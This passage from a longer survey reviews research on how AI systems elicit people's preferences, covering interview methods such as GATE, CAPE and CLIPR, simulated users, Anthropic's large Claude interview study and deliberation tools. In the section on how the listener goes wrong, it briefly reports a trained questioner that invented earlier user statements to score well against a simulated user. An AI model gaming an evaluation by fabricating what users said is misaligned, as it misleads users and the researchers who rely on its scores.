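The interviews improved these predictions in all three tasks, although for email addresses the improvement was statistically significant only with the made-up examples. The interviews beat the written paragraphs in 6 of 10 comparisons, or 7 of 10 when the score also rewarded speed. Yes-or-no questions did better than paragraphs in every task, but the study was too small to establish this for the task about stealing bread. For articles, the interviews did significantly better than labelling, especially when the questions were open-ended. People generally rated the interviews as no more mentally demanding than writing a paragraph, and often as less demanding.

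This success is modest, since six out of ten is close to even and each combination of task and method had only 20 to 30 people. GPT-4 is also an old model, and current ones ought to ask better questions. But the study used real people and tested the predictions against their later judgments, unlike much of the work that followed.

### Reacting to an example

For email addresses, the written paragraphs made GPT-4's predictions slightly worse than having no information. This may be due to chance, but Li and colleagues noticed that some people had described preferences they didn't hold. One wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted "user@domain.edu". This person probably hadn't thought of university addresses. They could judge an example just by looking at it, but writing a good rule required them to think of every kind of address in advance.

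Examples can also reveal that a description has several meanings. In *Let Me Clarify*, Holter, Sevastjanova and colleagues (2026) discuss someone who wants to rank essays by "originality". The word could mean a new idea, an unusual style or an unusual structure, and the person may not notice the difference until an essay with an unusual structure but no substance ranks first. Holter and colleagues argue that the person and the system then have to work out a meaning together.

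A person's reaction to an example can still mislead the model, because it doesn't show which feature they reacted to. In one of the GATE interviews, GPT-4 asked whether to accept "user@subdomain.example.com", apparently to find out about subdomains. The person said yes, but added that "example.com" was a bit weird. If they had just said "no" for that reason, GPT-4 might have concluded that they objected to subdomains.

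Examples also fail when they leave out what matters. Comparing two flats that both forbid pets doesn't help someone with a dog, and their choice doesn't reveal that they have one. People with no preference will also usually pick something if asked, as the shoppers did with identical stockings.

### Training on the questions that helped

Li and colleagues simply told GPT-4 to ask informative questions. A model can also learn from experience which questions are worth asking. Suppose someone requests a picture of a family having breakfast. The wood of the table matters a lot if the picture is for a furniture catalogue, and hardly at all if it is for a cereal box. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* trains a small model, Qwen3-8B, to ask about pictures as follows:

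1. Take a very detailed description of a photograph and split it into separate details.
2. Hide between 1 and 15 of the details, and rewrite the rest as an ordinary request.
3. Let the assistant ask questions. Another language model has the full description and plays the user, answering only what the assistant asks.
4. Have the assistant write a complete description, and count how many of the hidden details it contains.
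5. Run 32 such conversations for the same request, and adjust the assistant towards those that recovered more details than average.

The assistant can guess some details from the request alone, and it will get these right in most of the 32 conversations. Comparing each conversation with the average gives it little credit for these guesses.

The training improved the assistant's questions but not its guesses. When each assistant could ask as many questions as there were hidden details, the trained one recovered 78.2% of the details and the untrained one 27.7%. When neither could ask anything, the trained one recovered 13.6% and the untrained one 14.8%.

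*TO-GATE* (Dou and Liu, 2025) trains a language model to ask better questions by comparing good and bad conversations. For each task and invented user, the system generates ten conversations and selects the ones that make an ideal response most and least likely. It then learns to prefer the questions in the better conversation. Dou and Liu report a 9.32% improvement on standard tests of preference elicitation.

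### Calculating the next question

Bose, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, choose questions by calculation instead. Their system, CAPE, tries to find out how someone would like an assistant to explain things:

1. Before meeting the user, learn from other people's complete preference profiles which preferences go together.
2. Start by assuming that the new user is a typical member of that population.
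3. For each question not yet asked, calculate how much the answer should reduce uncertainty about what kind of person this is, and ask the best one.
4. Update the belief with Bayes' rule and repeat, for up to five questions.
5. Predict the person's preferences on all 15 criteria, including those it never asked about, and pass them to a language model that writes the response.

The quantity in step 3 is the *information gain*:

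information gain = H(z) − E[H(z after the answer)]

Here z is the kind of person the user is, H is the uncertainty about z, in bits, and E is the average over the answers the user might give.

Suppose that half of users like casual explanations and half like formal ones. When asked whether they want a conversational tone, 90% of the casual users and 10% of the formal ones say yes. When asked whether they want analogies, 60% of the casual users and 40% of the formal ones say yes. Before asking anything, the system has 1 bit of uncertainty about which style a user likes. An answer about tone reduces this to 0.47 bits, while an answer about analogies reduces it only to 0.97, so the system should ask about tone. A simpler system that asked the question with the least predictable answer couldn't choose between the two, because half of users would say yes to each.

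In an example from the paper, CAPE asks two users whether they want a conversational tone. One says yes, so CAPE next asks about humour. The other says no, so it asks about formal definitions. The strongest competing method, a language model trained by trial and error, asks both users the same five questions.

Bose and colleagues score the final responses from 0, for a generic response, to 100, for one written with the user's full profile. CAPE averaged 80.8 across four subjects, and the rival averaged 68.5. However, a system that asked no questions and assumed everyone had average preferences scored about 75.5. Five well-chosen questions therefore added only about five points, and most of CAPE's success came from knowing the population. Choosing questions at random worked nearly as well, needing six questions to match CAPE's five. The benefit should be larger for people with unusual preferences,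 but guesses based on the population are also most likely to be wrong about them.

### Looking for what nobody has mentioned

CAPE can ask only about criteria on its list. Hyk and Saisubramanian (2026), in *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making*, describe a system called CLIPR that finds its own topics:

1. Give a language model some sample requests with several possible responses. For "Get me something to drink with my sandwich", these might be iced green tea, water and coffee. Nobody tells the model which one the user prefers.
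2. Have the model list the ways in which the options differ, such as temperature and sweetness, and leave out any that the conversation has already settled.
3. Ask the user about one of these and add the answer to the conversation.
4. Repeat until the model judges that it knows enough or reaches a limit, then have it write a numbered list of rules.
5. If the rules later lead to unusually many mistakes, consider asking another question and revising them. Keep the revision only if it does at least as well on the decisions made since the last one.

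Step 5 stops the system from agreeing too readily with the user's latest remark. If someone says "anything's fine" on a busy morning, the system shouldn't erase a rule that has worked for weeks.

On three sets of test requests, CLIPR chose the preferred response 83%, 48% and 67% of the time. GATE did so 64%, 34% and 60% of the time, and a model with no information about the user did so 50%, 28% and 31% of the time. CLIPR also gets feedback on its decisions, so its lead over GATE may not be entirely due to better questions. In a separate study with 30 people, CLIPR outperformed the alternatives, and participants said it took less effort than a method that needed constant feedback.

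CLIPR still depends on its samples. If none of the sample drinks contains alcohol, nothing prompts it to ask whether the user drinks alcohol.

### Letting people correct the conclusion

Rather than ask better questions, a system can tell people what it has concluded and let them correct it. This is especially useful when the system has learned from choices, because any two options differ in many ways. A student who picks Brown University over Penn State probably likes small classes, but Brown also comes first in the alphabet, and a standard statistical model has no reason to favour one explanation over the other. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, address this problem in five steps:

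1. Show a language model many pairs of options and have it write reasons for choosing each one.
2. Condense these reasons into about ten named dimensions, such as how emotional a film is.
3. Score the options on each dimension, and work out how the dimension corresponds to the numbers that the preference model uses.
4. After each choice a person makes, show them in words what the model would conclude, for example that they love highly emotional films.
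5. Let the person remove a conclusion or, in another version, move it to a different point on a five-point scale from "prefer to skip" to "love".

The system then finds the weights θ, which represent how much the person cares about each dimension, by making this total as small as possible:

misfit to the person's choices + (λ/2)‖θ‖² + (μ/2)‖θ − θ̄‖²

The middle term keeps the weights small unless the evidence supports large ones. In the last term, θ̄ is what the person's corrections imply, and μ is how much those corrections count. If μ is zero, the system learns only from choices. If μ is very large, it relies almost entirely on what people say about themselves. The designer therefore has to decide how far to trust stated preferences over revealed ones, although tests on new choices can help.

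Wojtowicz and colleagues ran preregistered experiments in which 450 people judged moral dilemmas and 449 chose films. Focusing on the named dimensions made predictions of new choices more accurate, and people's corrections could improve accuracy further. Participants also preferred the resulting profiles and thought the predictions were more accurate.

The new choices are better evidence than people's approval of a profile, because people may approve of a profile that is wrong. In the choice-blindness experiments, many people accepted altered answers as their own. The dimensions also limit what people can correct. They captured only about 14–17% of the variation between options for dilemmas, films and wines. Much of the rest is probably irrelevant, but a person who loves films for their music can't say so if no dimension covers music.

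### How the listener goes wrong

All of these systems can misinterpret an answer, and some of their errors come from the question itself. Hyk and Saisubramanian give an example in which the system asks whether someone prefers "healthier options" such as fruit or "indulgent treats" such as cookies. The user replies "Definitely healthier options". They may mean it, since they go on to say they are on a diet, but the question's wording makes one answer sound better than the other.

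Li and colleagues tested whether being interviewed by a model changes what people want. They compared how often people said yes to each new case after an interview and after writing a paragraph, and found no effect. This is reassuring, but the comparison would miss changes in opposite directions, which cancel out in an average. Writing a paragraph might also change people's preferences, as writing down reasons did in the poster experiment. And the researchers measured people's later judgments, so the result is weak evidence about whether a leading question distorts the answer to that question.

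Fixed answer scales can lose information even when the question is fair. When GPT-4 asked one person whether they enjoyed articles about politics, they said they tried to avoid politics but sometimes liked to read political articles. A system like CAPE would have to record this as a number from 1 to 5 or as no preference. Li and colleagues let people answer yes-or-no questions in their own words, so their good results don't mean that yes and no buttons would have worked as well.

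Summaries lose information too. In an excerpt from Hyk and Saisubramanian's user study, the system asked whether someone liked cold or hot drinks *with a meal*, and they said "Cold, always". The system wrote a rule to serve all drinks cold. The same person wanted to avoid caffeine after 2 pm, which the system turned into a rule against caffeine "after lunch". A system that followed these rules literally would serve the person iced coffee at breakfast and, if they ate lunch at noon, refuse them coffee at 1 pm. Because the rules are in plain English, the person could easily correct both mistakes if they read them.

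Asking too few questions can also cause errors. In the training study on pictures, the trained assistants usually asked fewer questions than there were hidden details when they decided for themselves when to stop. They recovered 7.2 to 13.3 percentage points fewer details on average than when they had to ask one question per detail. The difference was no longer significant after the researchers accounted for the number of questions. CLIPR also relies on a model to decide when it has enough information, and models are often poor at judging their own uncertainty.

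A simulated user can also agree too readily. Bose and colleagues found that when they trained the rival questioner with a cooperative simulated user, the questioner invented earlier statements by the user, and the simulated user accepted them. The questioner scored well this way without learning anything. A real person would be more likely to object.

Even when the questioning goes well, it can make people less careful afterwards. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 180 people each faced three everyday decisions, such as choosing a flat or arranging to have a smart lock installed. Half first answered two questions about their preferences. The assistant gave everyone one correct response and two that each broke a stated requirement. For example, the assistant might ask whether the person wanted to install the lock themselves or have somebody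 do it, then offer a plan that respected that preference but missed the requirement to have the lock working within a week.

People who had answered the assistant's clarifying questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. They also spent less time checking the responses, asked for fewer changes and accepted more responses unchanged, including wrong ones. They were more likely to miss a mistake if it concerned something the assistant had asked about. Some of this is reasonable, because the responses fit their preferences better and needed fewer changes, but that doesn't explain why they accepted more mistakes.

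### Users whose wants are already written down

Many of the results above come from simulated users, which are language models that answer from a script. In *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, for example, Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025) use a language model to write a profile of someone's taste in films from that person's ratings. They then delete one fact at a time, starting with the most specific, and train another model to ask the question that would recover each fact. A simulated user answers from the profile and says "I don't know" if the answer isn't there.

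This is a sensible way to teach a model to ask about genres before directors, but it removes most of the reasons why people misreport what they want. The simulated user's preferences are specified exactly before the conversation, so it can't construct one while answering. It can also put them into words, and it has no reason to lie or to try to look good. The test measures whether the questioner can find a preference that somebody has already written down, but it is often unclear whether a real person has a settled preference to find.

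What counts as a correct prediction also varies between studies:

| Study | Who answered | What counted as correct |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 388 people | Their own judgments of new cases |
| *Learning to Clarify*, main test | Simulated users | Hidden details of a description |
| Bose and colleagues | Simulated users | A written preference profile |
| Dou and Liu | Simulated users | An ideal response based on a written persona |
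| Wojtowicz and colleagues | 899 people | Their own new choices |

Simulated users also behave differently from real ones. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), AI agents succeeded at customer-service tasks 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% of the time with simulated users. The simulated users volunteered all the relevant information at the start and stayed patient when the agent made mistakes. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) reports that simulated users were polite in 39.2% of their messages, compared with 19.9% for real people, and asked roughly twice as many questions. In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026), the simulated participants exaggerated their preferences, which made those preferences easier to infer.

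Making simulated users behave more realistically would fix only part of the problem, because even a vague user with a written profile still has a correct answer for the questioner to find. Designers can make a simulated user rude, forgetful or vague, and Bose and colleagues used one that volunteered nothing. Li and colleagues found that simulated people were fairly good substitutes for real ones on questions about articles and email addresses, but not on when it is acceptable to steal bread.

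### Real people

Training on simulated users can nevertheless help real ones. In a test of the assistant that asks about pictures, 76 people described photographs for it to recreate and could stop answering its questions whenever they liked. They answered an average of 2.8 questions from the trained assistant and 4.9 from the untrained one, yet the trained assistant's questions improved the likeness of the final picture by almost twice as much, though both improvements were small. Rounds with the trained assistant were also about a minute and a half shorter, although the questions and answers were longer.

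The participants could look at the photograph throughout, so they had a fixed target, like the Minecraft players with a house to copy. But someone who wants a picture for a birthday card may not have thought about the colour of the balloons until the assistant asks.

A more difficult test comes from Su, Liu and Hu (2026), in *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*. A language model interviewed 46 adults for about an hour, asking ten questions about different areas of their lives and then three to five follow-ups based on their answers. The participants also answered 25 questions about dilemmas with no correct answer, such as how to divide money or which of two obligations to put first. GPT-5 then tried to predict their answers:

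| What GPT-5 had | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 39.2% |
| Answers to the ten main questions | 39.5% |
| The whole interview | 40.0% |
| The interviewer's summary | 38.8% |

Guessing the most common answer among the other participants scored 40.7%, so the interview was no help. Tailored follow-up questions did no better than four fixed ones among the 26 people who answered both kinds. The summary did slightly worse than the ten answers, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The answers contained little that would help with these predictions, so this result doesn't show that summaries are harmless.

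The interviews did help GPT-5 guess people's personality types, so they contained some information about them. To find out why the interviews didn't help with the dilemmas, Su and colleagues had another language model examine 453 wrong predictions. In 85% of them, that model found nothing in the interview that pointed to the person's answer over the alternatives. For example, a man who says he values loyalty might or might not report a friend who cheats in an exam.

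The questions in the GATE study were much closer to the decisions GPT-4 had to predict. It asked people about stealing bread and then predicted what they would say about stealing bread, which probably explains why five minutes of questions could achieve more than an hour. An assistant should therefore ask about the decision it has to make, or one very like it. But better questions might not have fixed all the errors in Su and colleagues' study. Some people may have had no view on a dilemma until they read it, in which case no earlier interview could have recorded one.

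## Interviewing 80,508 people about AI

An interviewer can also ask people what they want in general. In December 2025, Anthropic invited users of Claude, its AI model, to an interview about what they hoped and feared AI would do, and 80,508 took part. *What 81,000 people want from AI*, published in March 2026, presents the results. Anthropic believes this is the largest and most multilingual qualitative study ever conducted. Claude asked the questions, chose the follow-ups and sorted the answers into categories, so an error at any of these steps could affect the published percentages.

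### From a pop-up to a percentage

Anthropic (2025) first tested the interviewer on 1,250 professionals. Researchers set a study's goals, Claude drafts a plan with questions, and the researchers edit it. Claude then talks to each person for 10 to 15 minutes, keeping to the plan but adapting its follow-up questions to the answers. Afterwards, it helps the researchers analyse the transcripts.

The December interviews were open for a week to people who had held a personal Claude account for at least two weeks. Participants came from 159 countries and used 70 languages, but about 23,000 lived in North America and 15,000 in Western Europe, compared with about 2,000 in sub-Saharan Africa.

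Three participants have posted what they say are their transcripts: *Interview with Claude* (2025), *anthropic research subject #80,508* and *what the ai*. These are hard to verify, but all three open with the same words and contain questions that Anthropic quotes in its report. The interviewer first asked what the person had last used a chatbot for. It then asked what they would have AI do if they could wave a magic wand, and what larger hope was behind that wish. Later it asked whether AI had ever taken a step towards this vision, and whether AI could develop in ways that went against it. Near the end, it asked the person to say more about something they had mentioned earlier.

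Sometimes a single follow-up was enough to correct an articulation error. In *Interview with Claude*, a visual-effects artist described connecting to their workstation from a plane to start a job they had forgotten to run. The interviewer pointed out that the story didn't mention AI. The artist had forgotten to type that an AI coding tool had found the right file from the little they could remember.

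After the interviews, Claude read each transcript and assigned the person one main wish:

| What people most wanted from AI | Share |
|---|---|
| Professional excellence | 18.8% |
| Personal transformation | 13.7% |
| Life management | 13.5% |
| Time freedom | 11.1% |
| Financial independence | 9.7% |
| Societal transformation | 9.4% |
| Entrepreneurship | 8.7% |
| Learning and growth | 8.4% |
| Creative expression | 5.6% |

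About 1% described no wish. Wishes about entrepreneurship were more common in Africa, where some people saw AI as a way to start a business without funding, and wishes for help managing daily life were more common in North America.

Claude recorded an average of 2.3 concerns per person. The most common were that AI is unreliable (26.7%), that it will harm jobs and the economy (22.3%), and that people will lose their autonomy (21.9%). About 11% had no concerns. Hopes and fears often went together. For example, people who valued emotional support from AI were three times as likely to fear becoming dependent on it. 81% said AI had already taken a step towards what they wanted, and Claude rated 67% as positive about AI.

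### From email to family

Many people began by talking about productivity but mentioned something else when the interviewer asked what being more productive would make possible. An office worker in Colombia said AI made them more efficient and had let them cook with their mother the previous Tuesday instead of finishing tasks. Anthropic writes that automating emails "became, in actuality, a desire to spend more time with family". It does not report how many people's answers changed this way.

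The phrase "in actuality" implies that the follow-up uncovered a wish people already had, but there are other explanations. Suppose Marta asks for help with her email. When the interviewer asks about the larger hope behind this, she says she wants more time with her children. She may have wanted this all along and seen email as an obstacle. She may never have connected the two until the interviewer asked, in which case her answer is a constructed preference. Or the question may have suggested the answer, because it assumes a larger hope and it would feel odd to reply that she just likes an empty inbox.

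The Colombian worker's answer looks like a wish they already had, because it mentions a particular day before the interview. People can choose a memory to suit the question, but they must already have that memory. The follow-up also didn't lead everyone to talk about home, since professional excellence was still the largest category.

The published transcripts contain both open and leading follow-up questions. The participant in *what the ai* wanted help with the technical side of 3D modelling. When the interviewer asked about the larger hope behind this, the participant said the help would let them work on independent games more often. Neither had mentioned games before, so this detail probably came from the participant.

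The visual-effects artist, when asked a similar question, said they wanted to be more organised, to stop worrying about forgetting things and to have AI buy the groceries. The interviewer then suggested that "the deeper goal is to free up mental bandwidth" for work that mattered to them, and asked whether that sounded right. The artist said "Yeah", then talked about how hard life is with ADHD. The suggestion may well have been accurate, since the artist had earlier mentioned wanting to further their career. But the artist agreed with only one word, and in the choice-blindness experiments many people accepted summaries that reversed their own answers. The suggestion also stays in the transcript that Claude later classifies. If Claude gives it too much weight, it could categorise the artist by what the interviewer suggested instead of what the artist said.

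Researchers could test which explanation is right by asking Marta what she would do with a free hour, both weeks before the interview and weeks after it. They could also vary the follow-up at random, so that some people hear about a "larger hope" and others hear "What would that let you get done?" The three explanations predict roughly these answers:

| Test | She already wanted it | She formed the wish while answering | The question suggested it |
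|---|---|---|---|
| Ask weeks before | Her children | No clear answer | No clear answer |
| Vary the follow-up | Mostly her children | Depends on the wording | Depends on the wording |
| Ask weeks after | Her children | Her children, if the wish lasts | No clear answer |

The early question could itself give Marta the idea, so a comparison group should skip it. Watching what she does with the time she saves would help less, because her employer may fill it. A freelance software engineer in France, who might want time off as much as anyone, told the interviewer that AI had not changed their ratio of work to rest at all, and that they just had to run faster.

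Anthropic reports no tests of this kind for the December interviews. The participant who wrote *anthropic research subject #80,508* reread their transcript three months later and was surprised by how little their views had changed. They still wanted to be the "conductor" who directs the AI's work. This is some evidence of a stable wish, but the transcript had just reminded them of what they had said. Anthropic has announced a study of how Claude affects people's wellbeing over time. For interviews completed after 23 March 2026, Anthropic also collects account data, which might let researchers compare what people say with what they do.

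Marta wants help with her email, and she may always have wanted more time with her children. Claude can record only one main wish, so somebody has to decide which answer to count. Half of all participants mentioned saving time as a benefit of AI, but only 11.1% had time freedom recorded as their main wish.

### How far to trust the percentages

The sample is so large that, if it had been drawn at random from Claude's users, the 11.1% for time freedom would probably be within about 0.2 percentage points of the true figure. But participants chose to use Claude and then chose to be interviewed, and Anthropic does not say what share of those invited took part. It acknowledges that active users had already found enough value in AI to keep using it, and that asking about hopes first may have made the interviews more positive.

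The magic-wand question also assumes that people want AI to do something for them. Anthropic (2026) published a separate survey of 51,993 Americans, which the polling company YouGov ran in November and December 2025. For most of the 14 work tasks it covered, a majority did not want AI involved in their own jobs. Someone with this view would have trouble expressing it in answer to the magic-wand question, and would also be less likely to have a Claude account.

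Misclassification could affect the results much more than chance. If Claude wrongly put one in ten of the people who wanted professional excellence under time freedom, that would move about 1,500 people, or 1.9 percentage points. The results also depend on what Claude was looking for. When it classified answers to the question about concerns, it found that 26.7% of people mentioned unreliability. When it searched whole interviews for complaints that unreliability gets in the way of good decisions, the figure was 37%. Both figures may be accurate, but a reader who sees only one could misjudge how common the complaint is.

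The main report does not give a figure for how often Claude's categories matched those of human readers, and it leaves the details of the method to an appendix. Anthropic's earlier study of emotional conversations with Claude included two pilot studies to improve the method and a manual validation. A similar validation here would show how much error to expect. Personal transformation and life management are 0.2 points apart, so even a low error rate could reverse their order. Researchers could also reword Claude's instructions and see how many people it put in a different category.

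Later readers can add errors. The Dong-A Ilbo, a South Korean newspaper, reported that 14.0% of people wanted to cut routine tasks to spend more time with their families. That is close to Anthropic's figure for life management, which its report rounds to 14%. Time with family falls under a different category, time freedom, whose figure is 11.1%.

In the pilot, 97% of the 1,250 professionals said that the conversation captured their thoughts well, and 99% would recommend the format. These ratings show that people liked the interview and suggest that they felt understood, but someone who accepts a wrong summary as their own will also say that it captured their thoughts.

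Anthropic also compared what people in the pilot said with how people use Claude. In the interviews, 65% described AI's main role as working with them on tasks, and 35% said it did tasks for them. In a separate analysis of Claude conversations, the figures were 47% and 49%. People may describe their use as more collaborative than it is, perhaps because that sounds better. But the two studies covered different people, who may also use other AI products, and some may rewrite Claude's output after the conversation ends. To test the self-reports properly, researchers would need to compare each person's account with how that person uses AI.

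People can also contradict themselves within one interview. All 125 creative professionals in the pilot wanted to remain in control of their work, yet many described times when AI had made the creative decisions. One artist estimated the split at 60% AI and 40% their own ideas. The estimate may be rough, but it shows that asking about a particular case can reveal details that a general statement about control leaves out.

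The answers about jobs have some outside support. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026) reports that people whose work is more exposed to AI were more worried about losing their jobs, as one would expect if they were describing a real worry. This finding doesn't help much with the wishes, because nobody has an independent measure of how much Marta values an evening at home.

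Some participants may also have had a reason to exaggerate, because Anthropic uses the December answers to improve its models as well as for research. A user who wants Claude to refuse fewer requests could hope to bring that about by complaining about restrictions. In the interviews, 11.7% of participants made such complaints. Most of them were probably sincere, since one complaint among 80,508 interviews is unlikely to change anything, but the interviews provide no way to identify those who weren't.

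### Who asks, and in what words

People may be more honest with a machine than with a person. The Irish Times describes evidence from Britain's Skills and Employment Survey, which has interviewed people face to face since the 1980s. In 2024 the researchers ran a parallel survey online. In the face-to-face interviews, 14% of people said they were dissatisfied with their jobs, compared with 23% online. The face-to-face figure had been 17% in 2012, so the nine-point gap between the two methods was three times the apparent improvement over 12 years.

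Francis Green, an emeritus professor who works on the survey, attributes the gap to "social esteem bias", meaning that people sometimes give a more positive account of themselves to another person. Some of the gap could also come from differences between the people who agree to each kind of survey.

An AI interviewer might avoid this bias and still hold a conversation. Nesta, a British innovation agency, has tested the idea in small experiments. At first, people gave short answers, and some used ChatGPT to look up the "right" ones. The results improved as the technology advanced and people could reply with voice notes. People who were sceptical of AI still tended to be brief, but others found the interviewer less judgmental than a person and easier to talk to. People who could use their first language instead of English said much more than they had in face-to-face interviews.

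So an AI interviewer may hear more from some people than from others. This is a particular problem when the subject is AI, because sceptics are the most likely to give brief answers. Anthropic's interviewer was also the product under discussion, which could make people more polite, but not everyone held back. The visual-effects artist ended by telling Anthropic that it didn't know everything, and asked whether it considered a single mother in a data-entry job redundant.

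Wording also matters. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five surveys that asked random samples of American adults about AI in different ways. The polling organisation Pew offered a middle answer, which 37% chose, while 52% were more concerned than excited and 9% were more excited than concerned. When Quinnipiac University asked whether AI would do more harm or more good, 55% said harm and 34% said good. Negative answers therefore outnumbered positive ones by nearly six to one in Pew's survey and by about 1.6 to one in Quinnipiac's.

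Roser concludes that wording affects the numbers but not the overall direction, since all five surveys found more negative views than positive ones. In Anthropic's interviews, by contrast, at least 60% of participants in every country, including the United States, were positive about AI. Some of this difference must come from the method, because Claude rated each transcript from 1 to 7 and counted 5 or higher as positive. But most of it probably comes from who took part. Roser left out polls that anyone can sign up for, because they can be badly wrong. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, compared with 3% in a random sample.

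Offering a list of answers can also make a large difference to the results. In the YouGov survey, people saw 20 possible harms from AI, and 64% were at least somewhat worried about job loss. In the interviews, only 22.3% of people raised jobs or the economy (24.6% in North America). The interviewees were AI users, who tend to worry less, but 54% of Americans who used AI at work every day still told YouGov they were worried about job loss. Much of the gap probably comes from the format, because a list reminds people of worries they wouldn't have thought to mention.

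The same may be true of hopes. When YouGov offered a list of 17 of them, 48% of people put curing diseases in their top three. In the interviews, societal transformation was the main wish of only 9.4%, even though that category covers disease, poverty and climate. The interview question was about what AI would do "for you", which leads people to think about their own lives. A company that used only the interviews might conclude that few of its users care much about medical research, when the wording of the question may explain their answers.

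### Asking what matters in a hard choice

A developer with a perfect record of people's wishes would still have to decide what to do when those wishes conflict. *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (Konya, Turan and colleagues, 2023) defines a person's will as their final, deliberate judgments about possible futures, and the will of humanity as the set of everyone's judgments. Unlike CEV, this definition doesn't require people to agree, but a developer still needs a way to combine their judgments, and Konya and colleagues take no firm position on which way is right. Two designs from 2024 offer possible answers, and neither starts by asking people for a wish.

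Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman proposed *moral graph elicitation* in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024). They wanted to know how a chatbot should respond to someone facing a hard choice, such as a girl who asks for advice about an abortion. A language model interviews each participant about what they would pay attention to when making such a choice, then summarises the answer on a "values card".

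For example, one participant might say at first that abortion is wrong, and another that it is the girl's right. When the interviewer asks what they would pay attention to, both might mention whether she is acting out of fear and whether she has someone she trusts to talk to. They would still disagree about abortion, but they would agree on something a chatbot could do.

Participants then read short stories about people who moved from one value to another, and judge whether each person became wiser. If enough participants say yes, the system draws an arrow from the old value to the new one. The network of arrows is the moral graph, and the values that the arrows lead to count as the wisest for that situation.

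Klingefjord and colleagues tested this with a representative sample of 500 Americans and three divisive questions. About 89% felt well represented by the process, and 89% thought the final graph was fair, even if their own value did not come out as the wisest. The values of people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often ranked at the top, although nobody decided in advance who counted as an expert.

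People tend to report what they are attending to more accurately than their reasons. But most participants were only imagining the choice, and what people expect to notice may differ from what they do notice. A language model also wrote the cards, and it could make two people's values sound more alike than they are. The 89% figures show approval, much like the ratings in Anthropic's pilot. The method adds a way for people to disagree about which values are better without anyone having to predict what they would think after years of reflection. In *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), Edelman, Lowe, Klingefjord and others argue that institutions as well as AI systems need richer descriptions of people's values than preferences provide.

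### Giving people a draft to criticise

Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a system that helps a group write a statement its members can support. They call it the *Habermas Machine*, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, and describe it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). It works as follows:

1. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a political question.
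2. A language model drafts several possible group statements from these opinions.
3. Another model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule uses the predicted rankings to select the best ones.
4. Members read the leading statement and write criticisms of it.
5. The system drafts new statements that take account of the criticisms, and selects again.

The experiments involved 5,734 people. Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, although the mediators were other participants, not professionals. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points on average. Groups also moved closer together in an online citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the British public.

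The criticism step addresses a weakness in Anthropic's design. Claude chose a category for each person after the interview, and Anthropic does not describe any way for people to see or correct it. Members of Tessler's groups can say when a statement misrepresents them, and the system then has to redraft it. Criticizing a draft is also easier than writing a complete opinion from scratch.

However, a draft also influences its readers. Some of the extra agreement may come from better understanding and some from people settling for the draft, and the rise in agreement doesn't show how much comes from each. A preference formed during the discussion may be exactly what a group needs to reach a decision, but it is weaker evidence of what the members wanted beforehand.

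The machine also doesn't check facts. If everyone in a group mistakenly believes that Fred's diamond is in box A, they can all endorse a clear, fair statement asking for box A. Tessler and colleagues suggest in a later essay, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, that such systems could help by giving people trustworthy information as they deliberate, though somebody would have to decide which information to trust.
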